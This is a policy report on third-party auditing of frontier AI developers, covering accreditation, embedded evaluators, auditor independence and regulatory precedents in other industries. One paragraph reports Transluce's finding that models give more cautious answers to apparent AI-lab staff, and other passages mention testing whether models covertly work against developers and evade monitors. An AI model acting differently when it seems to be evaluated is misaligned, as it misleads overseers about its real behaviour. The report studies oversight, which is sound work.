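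Homewood and colleagues outline three review packages. In the smallest, a Big Four firm reads public documents and organisation charts, the company acknowledges that a review took place, and no launch depends on the outcome. The largest adds subject experts, access to code and monitoring systems, a full list of controls and an annual schedule. It also requires the company to comply in key areas before some launches. A developer could truthfully describe either as a third-party review.

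Evaluators know models best, but they work in an immature field. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, said it is very hard to show that results hold outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies evaluations, said they are becoming less accurate as AI systems get more complex.

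In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they appear to be talking to. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that the models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI labs. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Outside evaluators who work at a developer's offices and use its accounts may therefore see a more cautious model than the public does. A routine auditor would have little reason to look for this difference, and Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, says that the field doesn't yet know how to solve the problem.

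### What accreditation and registration add

Buyers rely on accreditation instead of judging auditors' skill themselves. For ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, the relevant standard is ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025. It adds to the general rules for certification bodies by specifying what an audit team must know about AI and how long an audit should take. CEPA reports that the British Standards Institution was the first certifier in the UK to be accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 work.

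Companies were already getting certified before ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006. Schellman certified Anthropic in January 2025, about six months earlier. The standard should make certificates more consistent, which helps buyers compare vendors. It doesn't create frontier auditors, because it covers audits of management systems. The same accredited team could assess a frontier developer one month and a bank with a customer-service chatbot the next, and it wouldn't have to judge an attempt to draw out a dangerous capability in either case.

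Two California bills from 2025 took other approaches. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it early that year, would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. An applicant would submit a plan for auditing models and reducing their risks, and the attorney general would consider its expertise and its independence from the industry. A developer sued over an injury that its model caused could then cite the certificate in its defence. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would make auditors enrol with a state agency before they carry out AI audits required by state law, and would give the public a way to report misconduct. This describes the 2025 texts, which legislators could still amend.

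Under AB 1405, the state would know who is auditing and have somewhere to send complaints, but a SOC 2 firm could enrol without learning anything new about models. SB 813 comes closer to testing skill because the attorney general could turn down an applicant that lacked it, but the state would need its own experts to tell whether a plan was good or only well written. The bill's legal defence would also make mistakes more harmful, since a weak certificate could leave an injured person worse off than no certificate. The Illinois audit duty leaves a similar gap, because a routine auditor can meet its expertise requirement through experience of contracting specialists.

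A stronger scheme would test auditors on frontier work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose an accreditation programme with tiers and specialty endorsements, plus a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. An endorsement in biology evaluation, for example, could require a candidate to find an ability that the examiners had hidden in a model. Outside bodies test medical laboratories in a similar way, by sending them samples whose contents the sender already knows.

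### What the developers arranged in late 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces part of the text, which commits each company to work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The auditor or evaluator assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and an independent board committee receives the findings.

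The commitment is voluntary. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no detailed standards for what an auditor must test and names no auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it specifies no single testing method. Because the commitment calls for an "auditor or evaluator", an accountant who samples a year of monitoring logs would satisfy it, as would a laboratory that spends a month trying to get past the monitor.

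Desai (2026), Schellman's chief executive, argues in *Schellman CEO* that the accord has a giant loophole because it leaves open who is qualified, what independence requires and how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. She says two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with very different levels of rigour. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, as her article discloses, and one signatory is already a customer. An established audit firm would also find it easier than a small research non-profit to meet the requirements she proposes, which include minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. But lawyers who don't sell such audits read the accord the same way. Desai also concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system,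 and she welcomes a joint offering that pairs SOC 2 examinations with technical tests of AI agents.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced its first partner, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this capacity over five years. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

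The Accenture arrangement has the most money, but METR has the deepest access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and only METR's, the top one, comes close to an employee's. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. Evaluators in the bottom tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. At the time of the METR announcement in October, Anthropic described its other partnerships as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

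OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four evaluators: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests whether models scheme against their developers), and Goodfire (which studies the inner workings of models). The most detailed account of the terms comes from the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Developer | Announced size or length | Task | Main limit |
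|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic | At least $1 billion from each company over five years | Test models and safeguards | Access and publication terms still developing in October |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Review the assessment of chemical and biological weapons risk | Needs approval to publish |
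| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
| METR | OpenAI | One training run in the first phase | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
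| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Not specified | Analyse models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These evaluators have the skill that routine auditors lack, and they will look at unreleased models and training records that a SOC 2 auditor never sees. But thezvi notes that none of the four OpenAI agreements covers whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Under a state law like Illinois's, checking this is the auditor's main job. METR's work at Anthropic comes closer because it includes the company's practices. So the developers have hired skilled evaluators mostly for evaluation, and someone still needs to review compliance with the whole framework.

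### People, time and access

Apollo's six people will spend about 24 person-months at OpenAI, which is substantial for one question but very little for a whole company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and draw on decades of practice. He expects six people to spend most of their time just reading what an employee would receive.

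After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they were first given two days on site, then more visits that brought the total to six days. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as much less reliable than human researchers. An official relying on their report would need to know how much of it a person had checked.

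Funding is growing faster than the supply of people. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that it must hire people who might otherwise work at the frontier labs, and so competes with those labs for staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's article that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because a team can't audit a role it doesn't understand. By that standard, none of the teams in the table is large enough to audit a whole developer. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) predicts that the FRONTIER Act, one of the bills before Congress, would create a market for outside verification and so draw engineers, evaluators and insurers into the field, but that would take years.

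Much of a compliance review consists of confirming dates, approvals and versions, which accountants can do in quantity. If a Big Four team took on that work, six evaluators could spend their time judging whether the tests were any good.

Access limits what any team can do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships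 over time.

Approved lists matter because staff often know where the problems are. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves if they fear retaliation, breaching their confidentiality agreements or creating legal liability for the company. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes their account and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, the dismissals will make some of their former colleagues more hesitant to speak to an assessor.

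### Who pays, and who decides

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on evaluator independence. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the signatories want evaluators to meet at least three conditions. Evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier companies, have other significant commercial business with them, or accept payment that depends on what the evaluators find.

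Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and an ordinary fee doesn't breach any of these conditions. The ban on other business is harder for Accenture to meet. The two companies already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so a damaging finding about Claude could hurt its own sales. Goodfire raises a different doubt, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire is said to have declined. Anthropic accepts that direct payment is a stopgap and says that money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

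Some evaluators take no money from the companies they assess. METR does not accept payments from AI companies or donations from frontier companies' employees, though it uses extensive free model access and earns a small income from a contract with the European AI Office. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, takes no cash from frontier developers or their executives. It audited Google DeepMind without compensation, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

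Refusing fees doesn't settle whether an evaluator is independent. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The developer also keeps some influence over what evaluators write. When METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, although METR approved the final text.

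The best experimental evidence on auditor payment comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year trial in Gujarat, India. The state required heavily polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose and paid their auditors, who needed the regulator's approval, much as a developer chooses and pays an accredited certifier.

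The researchers randomly placed 233 of 473 plants in a reformed system and left the rest in the old one. For the reformed group, they assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had independent technical staff remeasure a random fifth of their readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59 percent actually did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the worst polluters making most of the reduction.

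The reform did not train anyone, so a lack of skill can't explain the old readings. The regulator's approval of the auditors had not prevented those readings either, which is a reason not to treat ISO/IEC 42006 or an enrolment scheme as a safeguard of independence.

The trial is also harder to apply to frontier AI for other reasons. The researchers can't say how much of the gain came from the pooled fee rather than the repeat measurements or the accuracy bonus, so a developer that only moved its auditor's fee into a pool might see a much smaller gain. A second team can check a smokestack reading or rerun a capability test on the same model, but it would struggle to repeat a judgement about whether managers had weighed the result properly. Random assignment also needs a supply of auditors, and only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model at present.

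The Gujarat reform stopped plants from choosing their auditors, but OpenAI and Anthropic still choose their evaluators. Even evaluators who refuse fees therefore face pressure, because they could lose access to the unreleased models their work depends on. Pooled funding would not remove this pressure unless someone other than the developer also chose the evaluator and set the minimum access.

Brundage and colleagues cover several of these points. They see an urgent need for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They would require auditors to disclose financial relationships, standardise the terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and impose cooling-off periods on people who move between developers and auditors. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund separate checks on the quality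 of audits, similar to Gujarat's repeat measurements. Of these proposals, the separate checks are probably the easiest to start, because they need no new law and no agreement on who pays the original auditor.

### Whether the existing auditor is a better choice

Defenders of routine audits often cite the auditor's relationship with the developer as a lasting benefit. A firm that has examined a developer for three years knows which team owns which control and where the company stores its evidence. Its staff have passed the developer's vetting and signed its confidentiality terms. A new reviewer might need months to reach that point, and outsiders can bring security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. METR disclosed two incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key to publicly available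 models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Recent experience suggests that developers can give secure access without a prior audit relationship. Anthropic gave its deepest access to METR, which had tested its models, rather than to Schellman or Accenture. Google DeepMind let AVERI work through a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where an outsider can run agreed analyses without taking the data away. Homewood and colleagues credit existing relationships with resolving security concerns, but they are writing about evaluation firms.

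An auditor's existing relationship with a developer can also make its frontier review less independent. A developer that provides a large share of an auditor's revenue can implicitly threaten to move its SOC 2 and ISO work elsewhere if the review goes badly. Homewood and colleagues expect this pressure to be strongest on smaller firms, and they advise developers to choose a reviewer that doesn't sell them other services. An existing auditor may also have to criticise its own work. For example, a frontier review might find that staff had been able to copy model weights unnoticed for two years, even though the same firm had given the developer's access controls a clean opinion in both years. Reporting this plainly would mean admitting that its own tests had missed the problem.

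Embedded evaluators can also grow too close to the company's staff. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, join the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Financial auditors face the same problem, and US law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step aside after five years. Evaluators could rotate too, although a team of six would lose much of its knowledge each time.

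The existing auditor is a sensible choice for weight security and record-keeping, because much of that work extends tests it already runs. For duties that concern the model itself, its knowledge of the company is useful mainly to a different reviewer, and the developer can share that knowledge without giving the auditor the job. The developer can authorise the auditor to brief the new reviewer and open its working papers, as accounting firms already do when a client changes auditors.

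## Checking the precedents: when routine audits became the base of stricter rules

If the capacity argument is right, regulators in other industries who replaced loose checks with strict ones should have found controls, records, assessors or staff worth keeping. The US electricity, public-company accounting, defence contracting and chemical industries all offer some evidence. Only accounting started with what AI developers have now, a yearly outside audit that each company buys for itself. Electricity started with voluntary policies, and defence contractors mostly attested to their own compliance.

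### Electricity

In November 1965 a power failure that began in Ontario left over 30 million people in Canada and much of the north-eastern United States without electricity. Utilities share electricity over connected lines, so one company that neglects its equipment can black out its neighbours. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) call such companies "weak links" in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND. Government investigators recommended voluntary reliability measures, and in June 1968 the utilities founded the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, or NERC.

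NERC had no legal power to enforce its operating policies and planning standards. Utilities followed them by agreement, and some companies did not fully comply. After a large blackout in the West in 1996, the western utilities' council started its own compliance programme in 1997, according to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 11*. First and Faugust (2025), in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*, trace the idea of a mandatory regime to draft bills from 1998, but Congress did not pass one until 2005.

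The blackout of 14 August 2003 left more than 50 million customers in Ontario and the US Northeast and Midwest without power, according to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4*. A joint US and Canadian task force traced it to northern Ohio, where power lines had sagged into trees that the utility, FirstEnergy, had let grow too tall. A software fault had also kept alarms from sounding in FirstEnergy's control room. The task force found that FirstEnergy had violated several policies of the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC). Those policies covered much of what went wrong, but utilities faced no penalty for breaking them, and the task force recommended mandatory standards with penalties.

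According to NERC's chronology, it turned its policies, planning standards and compliance requirements into 90 measurable standards, called Version 0, in November 2004, before the law required it to. They took effect in April 2005, but compliance was still voluntary. That August, the Energy Policy Act required the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify one organisation to write mandatory standards, and FERC certified NERC. According to FERC, it reviews and approves each standard, and either body can enforce them.

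Compliance with NERC's standards became a legal duty on 18 June 2007, according to Certrec's *A Primer on NERC 693*. This was 22 months after the statute, even though a full set of standards already existed. In Order 693, FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards that NERC had submitted by then, and told NERC to improve 56 of those 83.

This is the best precedent for the capacity argument. FERC inherited the standards, the organisation that wrote them, its engineers and its regional councils, and would have struggled to write rules for a continental grid without them. But NERC's voluntary policies had always addressed the hazard Congress wanted to control, while SOC 2 criteria have no comparable provisions on dangerous model capabilities. The closer AI counterpart to NERC's policies is the frontier safety framework, which state laws have begun to make binding.

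The industry's role in writing the standards also had a drawback. A 2019 federal review, cited by Mitch and colleagues, found that the grid's cybersecurity standards did not fully cover the practices that a leading standards body recommends. It is hard to say how much more reliable the mandatory regime has made the grid. Ten years in, Power Magazine's *Where Are We After 10 Years of Bulk Electric System Reliability Standards?* still left open whether the benefits were worth the costs of compliance.

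### Accounting before and after Sarbanes-Oxley

Public-company accounting is the closest precedent to SOC 2, which partly descends from it. Since 1977 the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act has required US public companies to keep accurate books and maintain internal accounting controls. In 1992 a committee of accounting and finance associations known as COSO published a framework for judging such controls, and the SOC 2 criteria now follow its principles.

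Companies already paid outside auditors every year, but the auditors looked at controls mainly to decide how much testing the accounts needed. Large banks had to report publicly on their controls, but most other companies didn't, and their auditors gave no opinion on the controls.

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and in June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had misstated billions of dollars of expenses. Arthur Andersen had audited both companies and given them clean opinions. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Accounting firms policed themselves through peer review, and weeks after Enron's bankruptcy another large firm, Deloitte, completed a review of Andersen and passed it.

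The Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed in July 2002. It required management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year, and the outside auditor to report on them too. Chief executives and finance chiefs had to certify the accounts personally. Congress also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audited, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise auditors.

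Almost everything else stayed the same. The same large firms did the audits, except for Andersen, which did not survive the scandal. Most companies judged their controls against the 1992 framework. In April 2003 the Board adopted the profession's existing auditing standards as its interim rules, much as NERC had started from its own policies. Larger companies began reporting under the new rules for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2004, a little over two years after the Act.

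The new regime then led to checklist compliance of its own. Companies complained that auditors were documenting trivial controls at great expense, and in 2007 the Board replaced its first standard for these audits with one focused on the greatest risks to the accounts. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted smaller companies from the auditor's report on controls.

So the controls, the framework and the trained staff could all be reused, but not the relationships between auditors and clients, since Congress regarded Andersen's ties to Enron as part of the problem. Congress had to supervise accountants differently, but they already knew accounting. The same firms would have to learn a new subject if they took on tests of dangerous capabilities.

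### Defence contractors

For years the Department of Defense (DoD) largely took its contractors' word that they followed its security rules. A standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires any company holding sensitive but unclassified defence information to meet the 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171, but no outside assessor had to confirm that the company did.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) gives some idea of the gap. The auditors selected 26 contractors from 12,075 with contracts worth at least $1 million. They excluded 17 because the contract had ended, involved no such information, or kept it on government systems. They found deficiencies at the remaining nine, in basics such as multifactor authentication, strong passwords and fixing known vulnerabilities. In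 a separate incident, classified information was left unprotected on a commercial cloud for almost two years.

Results from nine contractors, chosen by nonstatistical sampling, can't give a failure rate for the whole industry. But the auditors' findings about the department itself don't depend on the sample. Contracting offices had no process for verifying that contractors met the requirements, and the department did not know how much of its information contractors held.

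From late 2020, contractors had to report a score, with 110 meaning full compliance, and the date they expected to reach it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) also provided for deeper government assessments, which the Defense Contract Management Agency's *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)* carries out. A 2022 audit by the DoD Office of Inspector General nevertheless found that contracting officers had not verified compliance, though the new rule covered only contracts that the department awarded or extended after 30 November 2020. Five contractors in that audit had no automated controls on removable media, and four left unused accounts open.

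Some scores were probably also wrong. On 3 November 2026 two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million over allegations that they had submitted inaccurate assessments and had no written security plans for long stretches between 2018 and 2024 (Legal 500, *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors*, 2026). The government did not allege that anyone had broken into their systems.

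The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to close this gap with outside assessors. DoD introduced it in 2020 and revised it in 2021, cutting the levels from five to three and allowing more companies to assess themselves. Contractors began with self-assessments in November 2025. Outside certification was due to start on 10 November 2026, and about 80,000 companies were expected to need it (Poireault, 2026, *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*). The 110 security requirements had not changed, so DoD could reuse the existing controls and paperwork and lacked only the assessors.

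On 13 July 2026, four months before the deadline, the Pentagon suspended outside certification. Suppliers had complained of long waits for auditors and costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Reuters' *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*. Under a binding instruction in September, contracting officers had to remove the requirement from contracts.

MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2, DOD CIO Says More* quotes Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 for a small company that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that may assess itself. If the two figures are comparable, a company that assesses itself still pays about two-thirds as much. Much of that is presumably the cost of implementing and documenting controls that many of these companies had already promised in their contracts.

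Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer and the official responsible for the scheme, defended the pause with the false-assurance argument, saying that "Compliance doesn't equal security" and that a certificate is a check at one point in time. But the department has fallen back on self-assessment, with a few government-led checks, and its own inspector general had found self-assessment inadequate. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* reports similar doubts among contractors.

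MeriTalk reported a survey in which only 63 percent of contractors who had faced an outside assessor said they passed at the first attempt, although 97 percent had used an outside firm to prepare.

The pause was still in force on 18 November, when small contractors testified to Congress. One of them, Lyndon Lattie, said his five-person company had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, assessment and any fixes. He also said the department's reform task force had concluded that clearer marking of sensitive information would do most to reduce the number of companies facing such costs, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. Other witnesses described securing whole packages of data because nobody had told them which parts needed protection.

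Some of the work has continued despite the pause in CMMC Phase 2. The contract clause and the 110 requirements still apply, according to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review*. In a summer survey, 78.2 percent of contractors were still working towards certification or already had it, and only 23.3 percent of prime contractors were relaxing what they asked of subcontractors. Redspin, which ran the survey, sells CMMC assessments, and MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* does not describe how Redspin chose the respondents. It is still plausible that large buyers keep asking for proof they have come to expect.

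Frontier developers could easily afford certification at CMMC prices, so the cost objection that ended outside certification for small machine shops applies much less to them. The shortage of assessors is a more serious problem. DoD could not find enough people to check well-understood controls such as passwords and encryption, and far fewer people can judge attempts to extract dangerous knowledge from a model.

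### Chemical facilities

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards covered sites that held more than set quantities of high-risk chemicals. The Department of Homeland Security set 18 outcomes for these sites, such as deterring theft and controlling access, and let each site choose its own methods. Each site assessed its vulnerabilities and wrote a security plan, which the government reviewed. The programme aimed to prevent attacks, since more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of such sites. It is useful mainly as evidence of what remains of a strict regime when the law behind it ends. It offers little evidence of what a strict regime can inherit from earlier audits, because it did not replace a failed audit scheme.

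Congress let the programme's authority expire in July 2023. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which ran it, could no longer enforce the standards, inspect sites or require companies to report which chemicals they held. It also stopped checking people with access to those sites against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot do themselves.

The fences, cameras, written plans and trained security managers were still there when the law ended, and the agency kept a voluntary advice programme called ChemLock. It is much harder to tell what companies have maintained since then, because the agency relied on inspections to find out. Some of the regulatory programme was out of date even while the law was in force. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2020 federal review that found the department had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for these sites in more than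 a decade.

When the Pentagon suspended CMMC, defence contractors still owed the same security under their contracts and could still face a fraud claim for lying about it. Chemical companies, by contrast, lost the federal duty itself. Routine audits of AI developers are closer to the defence case because they rest on contracts and customer demand, so a developer would probably keep buying SOC 2 reports even if a legislature repealed its frontier AI law. This is an advantage, but it extends only to what customers care about, which is mostly the safety of their own data.

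### What regulators kept, and RAND's wider comparison

| Industry | Earlier arrangement | What the stricter regime took over | What it added | Had the earlier arrangement failed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Voluntary policies | Standards, NERC and its staff | Federal approval and penalties | Yes, in the 2003 blackout |
| Accounting | Yearly audits and peer review | Audit firms, control framework, auditing standards | Public reports on controls, an independent supervisor | Yes, at Enron and WorldCom |
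| Defence | Contractors' own statements | The 110 requirements and the paperwork | Outside assessors, now suspended | Yes, by the inspector general's findings |
| Chemicals | No comparable federal programme | Little | Reviewed security plans and inspections, until 2023 | No |

An oversight arrangement can fail and still be worth building on. In electricity and accounting, regulators kept both the rules and the people who understood the hazard, and had a working regime within about two years of the statute. DoD kept only the rules and had to find the people, and outside assessments are on hold six years after it introduced CMMC. Frontier AI looks more like defence in this respect. Routine audits would give a regulator many documents and a smaller number of relevant controls, but most of the people able to judge a model work elsewhere.

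Four cases are a small basis for that conclusion. RAND's wider comparison covers nuclear plants, contractors with classified information, health records and payment cards, as well as the grid, defence contractors and chemical sites. The text refers to seven regimes but the overview table lists eight, probably because it includes FedRAMP, which is missing from the later comparison table.

Mitch and colleagues combined these case studies with published research and 17 interviews, held between January and March 2025, with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They mostly asked which protections AI companies find hard to put in place and where the government could help, so the interviews are weaker evidence on how the older regimes performed. Few interviewees worked at an AI developer at the time, and some federal experts were reluctant to take part during the change of administration.

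From the cases they draw four elements that a working regime needs, and they later use them to design models for AI:

- **Leadership and institutional capacity:** somebody with the legal authority, money and expertise to run the regime.
- **Security requirements:** clear standards for what a company must protect and how well.
- **Compliance verification:** a way to find out whether companies meet the standards.
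- **Enforcement:** penalties, loss of a contract or licence, or public exposure.

They find that regimes weak in any of these had poorer compliance and more gaps in security. NERC lacked authority and enforcement before 2005, and defence contracting lacked verification. The US health department, which enforces the privacy and security rules for medical records, lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and breaches rose. The department had relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves, and it found widespread noncompliance when it started auditing a sample of them.

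Outside checks can be poor too. The payment-card industry runs its own certification, which relies partly on automated scans of merchants' networks. Independent researchers tested the scanning tools and found that some did not consistently detect known vulnerabilities, and that companies with serious weaknesses had received certificates.

Nuclear regulation makes better use of routine evidence. Plant operators send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission performance indicators and reports of events that could compromise security, and the Commission directs its inspections towards operators with repeated or serious problems. A frontier AI regulator could use a developer's audit exceptions in the same way. Repeated lapses in access reviews, for example, could trigger a closer look at the security of the model weights. This method depends on the regulator having its own inspectors, as the Commission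 does.

Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that companies publish too little about their security performance to support firm conclusions about which regimes produce the best security. This is the largest gap in their evidence, so the four elements describe only what helps companies comply with a standard. An official can use them to spot a missing piece in a draft law, but not to show that government inspections would prevent more thefts of model weights than an industry certificate would.

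## Checking for checklist compliance: what studies of certified firms found

Companies can get certified and still work much as they did before, as some payment-card merchants did in RAND's comparison. This is partly because outsiders can see a document far more easily than the work it describes.

A company's control might require a manager to review the list of people with access to customer data every quarter. One manager spends a day on it, asks team leaders about unfamiliar names and removes eleven accounts. Another scrolls to the bottom of the list and clicks "approve" within two minutes. Both leave a dated record with their name on it, and an auditor who checks that all four reviews took place will pass both. If the careful review prevents a break-in, nobody sees the benefit. Managers can shift their effort towards the record without intending any deceit, because they are busy and people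 ask them about the record and not about the accounts.

Sociologists described this pattern before SOC 2 existed. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt formal structures because society regards them as proper, then keep those structures separate from daily work so that the work can go on undisturbed. They called this "decoupling". Lauren Edelman applied a similar idea to American civil rights law in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). The law banned discrimination without saying exactly what compliance required, so employers set up offices and policies to show that they were paying attention to it, whether or not these changed whom they hired. Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) examined auditors, who often can't inspect the work itself and so inspect the organisation's system for controlling it. Organisations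 then reshape their work to produce the evidence that auditors want.

Edelman's account fits SB 53 well, since the law leaves developers to decide what most of its duties require.

Much of the statistical evidence on how often firms' practices differ from what their certificates imply concerns ISO 14001, the environmental-management standard, because governments keep records of pollution and violations at each plant. Like ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001, it is a management-system standard. It sets no limit on pollution, just as ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on a model's capabilities.

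### Separating the certificate from the kind of firm that gets one

If certified plants break pollution rules less often than other plants, the standard may have improved them. But plants with competent managers, who would have followed the rules anyway, may also have found the certificate easy to get. Researchers call this the selection problem. Selection can also make the standard look worse than it is in a simple comparison of certified and uncertified plants. Nemati, Zheng and Hu point out in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance* that heavy polluters may certify to ease public pressure and get fewer inspections.

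In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for selection in a study of 3,709 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution under the Clean Air Act. By December 2001, 151 of the facilities had ISO 14001 certificates. They calculated the share of months in 2000 and 2001 when regulators listed each facility as out of compliance.

The study first estimated how likely each facility was to certify, given its size, industry, emissions, inspections, neighbourhood and past violations. It then estimated the effect of certification on compliance, correcting for hidden traits that might affect both. The data on past violations came from 1995 and 1996, and ISO launched the standard only in October 1996, so certification can't have affected them. Facilities with middling records were the most likely to certify, while those that were always or never in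 compliance were the least likely.

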